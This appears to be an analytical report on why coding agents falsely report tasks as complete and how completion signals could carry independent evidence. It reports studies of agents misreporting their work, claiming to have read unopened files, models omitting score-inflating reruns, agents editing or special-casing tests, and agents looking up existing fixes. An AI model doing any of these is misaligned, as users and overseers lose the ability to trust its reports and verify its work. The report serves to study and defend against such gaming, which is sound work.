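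Advani also asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick out the false successes on tau2-bench. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. FaithDetector's results look much better, but it uses a newer model and checks individual claims about code, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

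Tang and colleagues studied the problems developers noticed in everyday work with coding agents. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions with Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and other agents for cases where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They found 16,118 such cases, and 22.58% of them involved inaccurate self-reporting. Most of the logs didn't include the name of the underlying model.

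The 22.58% is a share of breakdowns, or about 3,640 cases. Even if each came from a different session, at most 18% of sessions would have included one. Yang and colleagues checked the records themselves and found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of reports. The samples and definitions differ, but the gap suggests that developers leave many wrong claims unchallenged.

Inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of breakdowns between February 2025 and April 2026, but breakdowns became less frequent overall. The increase in share also wasn't statistically significant within either group of agents, those that work inside a code editor or those that run from the command line. This is weak evidence that agents are misreporting their work more often.

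In a more recent test, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text files. In two thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four fifths of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user about the gap, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such overclaims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

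### Honest error, unsupported inference or deception?

A false report is not always deceptive. An agent makes an honest error if it misreads its evidence, for example when counting files. It makes an unsupported inference if it claims more than its evidence shows, as the agent did after testing the plugin with a mock client, though such a claim can turn out to be true. An agent deceives only if it has information that its statement is misleading and makes the statement anyway to create a false belief.

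Yang and colleagues' records often show whether the evidence contradicts an agent's claim or merely fails to support it, but they rarely show why the agent made the claim. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause in about half of their cases of inaccurate self-reporting.

A coding agent may report that work is finished even after receiving evidence that it isn't. In AgentSWE, the evaluator gave Qwen3.6's web-research agent 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and reported that no citations matched. One round later, Qwen3.6 called the agent complete and validated, with all citations in order. The model may have ignored the feedback, lost track of it or deliberately hidden it.

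Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking often concluded in its written reasoning that an action should have succeeded, then told the customer that it had, without checking. That looks more like unsupported inference than deception.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI provides stronger evidence of deception. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way of training AI models. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

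Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that they borrowed from earlier work.

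Two write-ups are too few to estimate a rate. Owen and Bye also couldn't tell how much the behaviour reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The transcripts show that the models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, but not that they omitted the reruns to mislead readers. Owen and Bye add that the descriptions of the methods weren't directly untrue. A detector that checks only the claims in a report could therefore approve one that misleads by omission.

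## How can an agent pass its checks without finishing the task?

An agent can truthfully report that every test passed and still leave the task unfinished. This can happen in three ways:

- The tests are too weak to catch what the agent got wrong.
- The tests detect the right event, but something other than the requested feature caused it.
- The agent has changed the tests, or has written code to satisfy those particular tests instead of the request.

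Weak tests and misleading evidence can lead both an agent and its user to believe that an unfinished task is done. But an agent that changes a failing test has already seen a sign that the task may be unfinished.

### Wrong patches that pass weak tests

Most of the evidence about weak tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report and the project's code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch counts as a solution if it passes the benchmark's tests, including those the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Many researchers use SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened selection of 500 tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks for this selection and discarded 68.3% of them.

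Even after this screening, many wrong patches pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches that the 30 leading agents had submitted by the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

In one task, the agent had to change how Django, a Python web framework, hands a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the correct fix converts it first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, although they would fail on a password stored as a number.

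Yu and colleagues had a model write the stronger tests in stages. The first set rejected at least one patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for relevant code that the first set had missed raised the count to 198, and adding tests to catch plausible but wrong versions of the fix raised it to 251. Like the mutants in mutation testing, these wrong versions exposed many gaps in the tests that coverage had not.

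Stronger tests can also reject correct work. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details of the developers' own fix, so they revised or removed those tests. With all 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total.

Nobody can give an exact share of wrong patches, because the problem reports don't always specify what the software should do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier audit of 877 passing patches. Running all the developers' tests, instead of the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated tests found that 260 behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

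Some wrong patches pass because the grading program misreads the test results. *UTBoost* (2025) found 79 such patches on SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the program treated a line of description as the name of a test.

Harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the faults make correct work fail, for example when a test requires something the instructions never mention. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem that reviewing engineers cited most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. A review assisted by agents put the figure at 4.1%.

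These percentages may be too low, because OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on failed attempts, and tasks with lenient tests produce few of those. When Yu and colleagues applied their stronger tests to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points. But they had sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the fall would probably be smaller across the whole benchmark.

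### Would the project accept the patch?

A patch can also do what the tests require and still not be good enough to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

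The reviewers also assessed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' approval rates were about 35 percentage points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment and about 24 points below after it. After the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

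Only some of the rejected patches in that half were unfinished work, meaning they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

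### When a model also writes the tests

Ordinary tasks don't come with hidden tests, so an agent often has to rely on tests that a model has written. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment with 449 tasks in which two models wrote patches, ran model-generated tests on them and then revised them. The researchers withheld the benchmark's own tests until the end.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
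| First patches that passed the generated tests | 229 | 176 |
| Of those, failed the benchmark's tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed the generated tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of those, failed the benchmark's tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the benchmark's tests rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. So most of the apparent progress came from patches that passed the generated tests without solving the task. Both models are now old, and the experiment covered only one way of revising patches.

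More recent work suggests that model-written tests still don't reliably distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks. It reports that the best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in the sample for only 9% of tasks. This standard is strict, since one misjudged patch is enough to fail a task. The "correct" and "incorrect" labels also come from the original benchmarks' tests, which can be wrong.

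People also write patches that pass the tests without being correct. In a study of small programs that Wu and colleagues cite, novice programmers' patches passed the tests they had worked with but failed a separate set. An agent differs partly in how many patches it can try. In another study they cite, among the patches that two older automatic repair programs could generate, wrong ones that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the set of candidates was larger, accepting an early passing patch produced fewer correct repairs. Those ratios may not hold for language models, but an agent that keeps trying until the tests pass has more chances to find a wrong patch that passes.

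An agent that writes both the code and the tests can put the same mistake into both, as in the earlier example of the "gold" customer rule. A developer can do this too, but a colleague who reviews her work may notice because he has read the request himself. If the same model also does the review, it may misread the request in the same way again.

### A flush from the wrong place

In the Django password task, the test didn't include the input that would have exposed the fault. A test can also exercise the right feature and still pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces such a case in another Django task.

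Programs often hold output in memory and send it in batches. Flushing immediately sends whatever is waiting. Django's commands print through a wrapper, an object that passes text to the real output. Calling the wrapper's `flush()` method didn't flush the real output, and the task was to fix that.

Qwen3-Coder, a small coding model, left `flush()` as it was and made the wrapper flush the real output after every write. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes some more text and then checks whether the real output was flushed at any point:

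| Step in the test | Developers' fix | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | No flush | Flush |
| Call `flush()` | Flush | No flush |
| Write "OK" | No flush | Flush |
| Has there been a flush? | Yes, so the test passes | Yes, so the test passes |

Qwen's patch also passed the other official checks that Gao had chosen in advance, and the agent reported that the problem was fixed. Gao then changed the test to clear its record of flushes after the first write and check for a new flush during the call to `flush()`. The developers' fix and a patch by another small model, Devstral, passed the changed test, but Qwen's patch failed.

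Qwen's patch also added a new fault. Some output objects accept text but have no way to flush it. Django could write to these objects before the patch, and still can with the developers' fix, but with Qwen's patch it raises an error.

The official test was even less specific than it looked, because it passes even if somebody deletes the call to `flush()` from the developers' fix. Gao had expected that fix to produce one flush, but it produced two, apparently because Python also flushes the wrapper when disposing of it.

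Django's developers wrote this test, so the ambiguity came from people. The test served their purpose because it failed on the old code and passed on their fix. A human programmer could also have written Qwen's patch, and might have believed it worked after seeing the text appear on the screen immediately. As with the health check in the previous section, which an agent ran on an older revision, the observation was real but didn't support the claim.

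Sometimes the tests depend on the code that an agent edits in order to run. In another of Gao's cases, an edit broke a Django function that the test runner used, so neither of the two requested test suites could start. Four attempts at the task had this problem, and in one the agent still claimed a fix. The problem is older than coding agents. Wu and colleagues mention an early study of automatic repair in which a patched version of PHP, a program that runs other programs, was used to help evaluate its own tests.

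### Correct verdicts with faulty explanations

Gao also studied how well models interpret the results of checks. Two models had to judge 16 checks from records of earlier runs. Some of the records were incomplete, and the models saw the original problem report in only half of the cases. This made 128 cases in all:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict, with facts and scope also correct | 95 |
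| Correct verdict, but some facts wrong | 16 |
| Correct verdict and facts, but a claim that went too far | 11 |
| No usable verdict | 6 |

All 122 verdicts that the models delivered were correct, so a program that checked only the verdicts would have approved 27 reports that contained a factual error or claimed too much. A model can also get the facts right but fail to give the right verdict. In one part of another experiment, a model stated the facts correctly in 40 of 50 cases but gave the right verdict in only 32, because in eight of those 40 it wrongly declined to reach a conclusion.

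These results show that such errors occur, but not how common they are. The flush case involves one task and one patch, which Qwen produced twice under different instructions. Gao's main repair experiments covered 118 attempts by two small models at 31 tasks, which Gao chose because they suited the question. Ordinary tests already caught several of the other faults Gao analysed.

Gao's procedure, which tells agents to analyse what each check establishes, gave no consistent overall advantage. In one comparison, agents chose the right patch in 6 of 8 attempts with Gao's procedure and in 6 of 8 with an ordinary one. When they also had to predict every test result correctly, they succeeded three times with the ordinary procedure and never with Gao's. Gao's cases are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than that this procedure solves it.

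### Agents that change or target the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tasks that they couldn't pass honestly, to measure how often the agents would get round the tests. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. For the sales-tax function, an altered test might require $10.80 when the correct answer is $10.79. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so they counted any pass as cheating.

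GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one of the tests' expected answers had been altered, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks in another version, where the tests required two incompatible answers. Some agents changed the tests, and others wrote code that handled the test cases specially. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly changed the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of approaches.

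Instructions made a large difference on short problems and a smaller one on realistic projects. The next table shows cheating rates on tasks with incompatible tests:

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
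| An option to stop and ask for help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It worked well for GPT-5 and o3, even though the strict instructions had already told them to stop if they found a faulty test. A likely reason is that the option ended the task, while an agent without it kept receiving messages that its submission had failed.

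Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read but not change the tests avoided most of that loss. This restriction worked best for models that mainly cheated by editing tests, since an agent that can read a test can still write code just to pass it.

We can't infer much about everyday work from a rate of 76% on impossible tasks, because most everyday tasks have an honest solution. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *CheatBench* that an agent given a contradictory test may repair it and say so. That would break the instructions in Zhong and colleagues' experiment without deceiving anyone.

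### Newer models

AI companies publish similar measurements in system cards, the reports that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when told not to. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%.

A warning had even less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts. Their cheating rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%, and the warning lowered them by an average of about 6 percentage points. In Phan and colleagues' tests, telling agents to do their own work or not to cheat often reduced cheating, but one model cheated more after such a reminder.

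Other studies have looked for cheating on tasks that do have honest solutions. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to examine 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly gained, or tried to gain, credit in an illegitimate way. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose steeply and then fell:

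| Company | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in violations to better-behaved models, because the agents didn't all have the same access to the network and to old versions of the code. But differences between tasks don't fully explain the fall, since on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5 had violations in 24 and Fable 5.1 in 4.

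In many of the violations, the agent looked up the existing solution. This makes a benchmark score meaningless, but the copied code may still work, and a developer who only wants a bug fixed may be happy with it. The violation rates therefore don't measure how often agents leave work unfinished.

Phan and colleagues also counted attempts to look up the existing fix in software tasks that the agent was supposed to solve independently. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did this. Muse Spark 1.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did it in 50% to 68% of the tasks, and three other agents did it in 5% to 15%. GPT-6 Sol still averaged 72% across ten kinds of task, so a low rate on software tasks doesn't mean an agent is honest elsewhere.

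Restricting access works only if it covers every route to the protected material. Luo and colleagues closed one route to a hidden test, and the original cheat stopped working. But when they ran agents on the task again, one of seven attempts found another copy of the test. After they removed that copy, none of the new attempts reached the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a more serious weakness in three benchmarks, whose graders accepted results from an environment that the agent could alter. An attack that solved no tasks scored 100% on all three.

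### Why an agent may be more tempted than a developer

Human developers also bypass their tests, but reviewers and the prospect of having to work with faulty code later discourage them. An agent may never work on the project again after its session ends, and its user may not read the changes to the tests.

Training can also encourage agents to pass checks without finishing the task. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If passing the tests earns the reward, training can reinforce a wrong patch or a shortcut as readily as a real solution. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that improve themselves. If the program that judges each version has a flaw, the system gets better at exploiting it instead of doing the task.

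There is some evidence that this happens. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents had learned, among other things, to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Yu and colleagues suspect that rewards for passing tests explain why so many of the patches they rejected were incomplete, but they didn't test that explanation.

On matched tasks outside software engineering, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than several newer agents. They found fewer of the opportunities to cheat that Phan and colleagues had planted, and they took a smaller share of those they found. So the newer agents' greater skill at finding shortcuts explains only part of the difference, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the rest came from training.

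## What should an agent's completion signal contain, and which lessons carry over?

Agents can already tell other programs that a task is "completed", but the common formats don't require evidence that the work was done, and in most cases the word means only that the agent has stopped.

### Who sets "completed" today

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to use outside tools. If a tool takes a long time, the server running it can return a task number immediately, and the agent's software then checks the status at intervals. According to MCP's *Tasks*, the server sets the status to "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled".

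The status "failed" applies only to errors in the exchange of messages between the two programs. If the tool itself reports an error, the task still counts as "completed". For example, if an agent uses a tool to run the tax function's tests, and the tool marks its answer as an error because one test fails, the status is "completed" and a program has to look inside the answer to find the failure. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) describes this as a clearer separation between the two kinds of error. I agree, as long as nobody takes "completed" to mean that the work succeeded. The task also has times and an optional message, but no field for a revision or for evidence.

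Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for delegating work from one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and the project finalized version 1.0 in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the agent doing the work as opaque, so the client (the program that delegated the work) can follow the task's states but can't examine the agent's tools, memory or plan. Four of the nine states are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. An agent uses "rejected" when it decides not to do the task.

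Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "completed" as having finished successfully, but lets the agent's side decide what counts as success. In Ghumare's sample code, the server reports "working", calls the agent, passes on the text it returns without checking it, and then reports "completed" with the message "Done!". The sample is deliberately simple, but a real server could do the same and still follow the protocol. A task has fields for its output, message history and custom data, so an agent could include test results, but a client can't count on finding them.

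The A2A documentation page *Life of a Task* leaves the final decision on whether a result is acceptable to the client. Under its rules, a finished task can't restart, so a correction becomes a new task and the earlier result stays unchanged. Build systems could copy this rule. On GitHub, by contrast, a successful rerun replaces the failure in the combined status.

Coding products differ more in who decides when the work is done. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenHands each have a `/goal` command that keeps the agent working until it meets a condition the user wrote. Claude Code also has hooks, which are scripts or prompts that it runs at set moments, such as when the agent stops.

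| Product | Who decides that the work is done | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Codex `/goal` | The working agent | Its own judgment of the condition |
| Claude Code `/goal` | A second, smaller model | The conversation so far |
| OpenHands `/goal` | A second model | File contents, command output and test results in the transcript |
| Claude Code stop hook | The user's script or prompt | Whatever the user chose to check |

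OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex stops when it's "confident it has reached the stopping condition" and advises users to name the commands or files that prove progress. OpenAI's *Prompting* adds that the goal text is both the agent's first instruction and its completion criterion. An agent that misreads the text at the start will therefore probably misread it the same way when deciding whether to stop.

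Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes a more independent arrangement. After each turn, a second model judges the goal "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" and gives a short reason. If a command is still running in the background, Claude Code postpones the decision. But the second model can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has put in the conversation. In the earlier example of an agent that filtered a code checker's output and reported "All clean", the second model would have had only the filtered line. OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop* gives its judge a stricter instruction, to look for "authoritative evidence", but the judge works from similar material.

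A stop hook can avoid this problem by running the tests itself. Anthropic also lists a hook that runs when Claude Code is about to mark a single task as completed.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) proposes that a worker's own report can move an attempt only as far as "outcome ready", and that the work counts as complete only after independent evidence confirms it. Jarmak cites a set of 1,750 runs by four models in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. Treating that model's submissions as completed work would have been wrong more than half the time.

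### Checks that a model writes in advance

Independent evidence requires a check, and most everyday tasks don't come with one. Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, has a model write a verifier program before any agent attempts the task. The model receives the task and the starting files or data, but no solution. The verifier later examines an attempt and returns PASS, FAIL or no verdict.

The researchers compared these verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own checks, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official checks proved unreliable. They used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

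κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 attempts and agree on 90 of them. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only 0.44, in an example from Jarmak. Zhang and colleagues also counted every missing verdict as wrong. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven ordinary agent programs, all using the same model:

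| Benchmark | What the verifier examines | Veritas | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | Messages, and the database before and after | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | The changed code | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The final files | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science 0.1 | The final files | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Most of the mistakes were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A gate that strict would let few bad results through, but it would also reject more than half of the good ones. Trying again wouldn't help an agent whose work was already correct.

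These scores may overstate how well the method works. The researchers constructed most of the attempts themselves, for example by leaving out a line of a correct patch, and real attempts may be harder to judge. They also ran each configuration only once, and the method's lead over the other programs was sometimes small.

Several of Veritas's rules would be useful in any completion signal. One is that a comparison of the state before and after the work, where the verifier can make one, outranks anything the agent wrote, because an agent can write that a booking is cancelled without cancelling it. In one customer-service task, the database had no record of an identity check. An ordinary program's verifier accepted the attempt because the conversation contained a date of birth, while Veritas's verifier rejected it.

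If no available evidence can show whether a requirement was met, the verifier has to list it as unchecked instead of inventing a test. Veritas also tests each verifier on work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files. If the verifier accepts that work, Veritas generates a new verifier. For the same reason, Jeon advises testing a release gate with an input in which every case fails.

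More checks didn't always make the verifiers better. Without the rules for writing checks, such as judging results rather than implementation details, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the plain program Veritas is built on. The model still had the extra information about the task, but used it to write more conditions that correct work failed to meet.

### Which features of build status carry over?

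The verdicts in this table are inferences from the software history and the agent studies. No experiment seems to have tested these features individually on agents.

| Feature | Evidence from software | Agent failure it would address | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the worker computes the result | A shared build machine ended the excuse "it works on my computer" | Two AppWorld agent designs reported "success" in every status they wrote | Carries over |
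| The result names an exact revision | Bitcoin Core's badge showed builds of later code | An agent called a new fix healthy after checking an older revision | Carries over |
| Anyone concerned can open the log | Developers could look for the error instead of arguing about the colour | Agents claimed to have read files they had never opened | Carries over with changes |
| Failed, skipped and unknown are separate states | GitHub accepts a skipped check even when it is required | An agent claimed a fix although neither test suite could start | Carries over with changes |
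| The result states its scope | A badge predicted whether a package had tests, but hardly how many | Agents overstated success in 69% of the claims that users successfully challenged | Carries over with changes |
| Retries stay on record | A passing rerun hides the earlier failure | Two models omitted or played down reruns that had inflated their scores | Carries over with changes |
| The worker can't alter the checks | Developers got builds to pass by disabling tests | Agents edited tests they had orders to leave alone | Carries over with changes |
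| A failure blocks the next step | IMVU refused new commits while the build was red | Users accept an agent's work with little review | Carries over |
| A failure brings blame | Goat horns, and Mozilla's "guilty" column | None | Does not carry over |

A build log is mostly program output, but an agent's transcript mixes that output with the agent's own account of it and can be too long for anyone to read. The service that runs the checks should therefore save their raw output separately, and the completion signal should include facts a program can compare, such as exit codes and the number of tests that ran.

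Gao suggests recording five things about each piece of evidence: the version of the source code, the check, how far it got, the operation it concerns, and the event that made it pass. How far a check got matters because a crash during startup is different from a failed assertion. Gao labels the crash UNKNOWN because the test never checked the code.

An agent's completion signal should distinguish the same states as software checks, including "skipped" and "unknown", but the rules for acting on those states often shouldn't carry over. GitHub accepts a skipped check, which may be reasonable when a maintainer chose what to skip. If an agent can influence which checks run, a gate should stop on "skipped" or "unknown".

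A completion signal has to start from the request to state its scope, because a count of passing tests doesn't show which parts of the request the tests cover. Aircraft developers address this by linking every requirement to a test. An agent would only need to list its task's requirements briefly and match each one to a check or mark it "unchecked".

Retries need more careful treatment for an agent than for a build. An agent normally edits the code after a failed test and tries again, so failures on earlier revisions are part of the work. Repeated runs of the same revision are more suspicious, because the code is the same and only chance can change the result. The number of revisions is still worth recording, since an agent that tries many patches has more chances to find a wrong one that passes. Jarmak's design separates these cases by giving each corrected version a new identity, so nobody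 can overwrite a verdict.

Agents have a legitimate reason to write tests, so a project can't forbid every change to them. It can make the required tests read-only for the agent, which reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench. Tests that the agent adds can go in separate files and not count towards acceptance. The agent also has to be kept from editing the software that runs the tests and reports their results, because otherwise it could fake a pass without changing the tests.

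A consequence for failure works only if something enforces it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which stops the work. GitHub's first commit statuses were only advisory.

Blame gave developers a reason to hide failures. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a penalty during training, which could have the same effect, and an agent lacks the social pressure to be a good colleague that can restrain a developer. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask for help. An agent's completion signal should therefore include an easy and acceptable way to report "I couldn't do this". Claude Code's "impossible" and A2A's "rejected" partly provide this.

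### A completion record for one bug fix

Suppose the shop rounds every total up to the next cent, so a $10.01 item with 8% tax costs $10.82 instead of $10.81. The old test with a price of $9.99 never caught this, because $10.7892 becomes $10.79 whether the program rounds up or to the nearest cent. The owner asks an agent to make the program round to the nearest cent, with half cents rounded up, and to refund the customers who paid too much.

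The record below is an illustration, not an existing standard. A CI service fills in most of it, and the short codes stand for much longer digests.

| Field | Value | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The text of issue 412, digest `61fe` | Owner |
| Requirement 1 | Round to the nearest cent: check `rounding`, 3 tests | Owner, before the agent starts |
| Requirement 2 | Change nothing else: check `existing`, 48 tests | Owner, before the agent starts |
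| Requirement 3 | Print the same total on the receipt: check `receipt`, 4 tests | Owner, before the agent starts |
| Requirement 4 | Refund the customers: unchecked | Owner, before the agent starts |
| Agent's claim | Ready for checking | Agent |
| Revision | `b7e1` | CI service |
| Tests and settings | Digest `5ad0` | CI service |
| Environment | Digest `e39c` | CI service |
| Results | 3 of 3, 48 of 48 and 4 of 4 passed | CI service |
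| Runs of this revision | 1 | CI service |
| Earlier revisions submitted | 2, both failed | CI service |
| Log | Link and digest | CI service |
| Signature | Covers all the fields above | CI service |

The agent supplies only one field of the signal, and that field can't mark the work complete. The signal includes the environment because Jarmak ties a verdict to the version of the work, the version of the verifier and the environment in which it ran. The signature makes later changes detectable, as in the attestations CI services can already produce.

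A program merges the change only if all of these are true:

1. The revision in the record is the one that the project is about to merge.
2. The tests, settings and environment match the owner's copies.
3. Every required check ran all its expected tests, and every test passed.
4. Each check passed the first time it ran on this revision.
5. The signature is valid.

Here is how the rules work in four cases:

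| What happened | What the record shows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tidied the code after the tests passed | Results for `b7e1`, although the project is about to merge `c04d` | Refuse (rule 1) |
| The receipt database was down, so CI skipped its tests | `receipt`: 0 of 4 tests ran | Refuse (rule 3) |
| One old test failed twice and then passed | Three runs of `b7e1`: failed, failed, passed | Refuse (rule 4) |
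| The new code rounds half a cent down | All 55 tests passed the first time | Accept, wrongly |

To fix the stale result, the service only has to test `c04d`. For the skipped check, the program should return "unable to determine" rather than "failed", so that someone repairs the database instead of sending the agent to look for a fault in the code.

Rule 4 would refuse about 5% of correct fixes if each of the 55 tests failed by chance in 0.1% of runs, independently of the others. A maintainer could then examine the log and quarantine the flaky test, but the agent couldn't make that exception for itself. A larger suite would need a less strict rule, such as one that allows one retry of the failed test and shows the retry in the record. Even a first-time pass doesn't rule out an intermittent fault, which may not have appeared yet.

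### The false completion that gets through

In the last case, the code handles $10.01 correctly, but a $1.50 item with 5% tax comes to exactly $1.575, and the code charges $1.57 instead of $1.58. The owner wrote all three rounding tests with a rate of 8%. At that rate, a price in whole cents never produces exactly half a cent, because the fractions are always multiples of 0.04 cents and 0.5 isn't one of them, so more tests at 8% would not catch the error.

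Mutation testing could expose this gap, because a mutant that changed how the code treats half a cent would survive all 55 tests. But somebody would have to run it and compare the surviving mutant with the request. A record can include a mutation score, but the score doesn't guarantee that the owner thought of every case.

Gao's repair experiments show the same limit. Gao counted an attempt as a supported completion only if the agent had edited the code and declared it fixed, two named checks had passed on the final version, and both passed again after the agent stopped. Of 118 attempts, 33 met this standard. The published results imply that at least six of those were wrong. Two contained the patch that flushed output from the wrong place, and four others failed broader tests. Gao chose the tasks to study such problems, so six in 33 isn't a typical error rate. However, the standard was stricter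 than that of most products.

The record also includes no check of the refunds. This evidence is enough for the program to merge the code, but not to close the issue. The program couldn't make that distinction from a single "completed" status.

### Work outside the repository

A revision identifies every file in a project, but not the emails an agent sent or the payments and database changes it made. To check the refunds, the owner would need a list of affected orders and a comparison of the payment records before and after, much like Veritas's comparison of databases. Other people may also change those records, so the result would apply only to a particular moment.

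An interruption can also leave the outcome unknown. If the agent's program crashes after the bank has paid a refund but before the agent has recorded it, a replacement agent may pay the customer twice. Jarmak describes the usual protection, in which the program first records its intended action under a unique number. After a crash, its replacement repeats the request with the same number, and the bank's system has to either return the earlier result instead of paying again or flag the case for someone to resolve. The only accurate status is "unknown" until the earlier result comes back or someone resolves the case.

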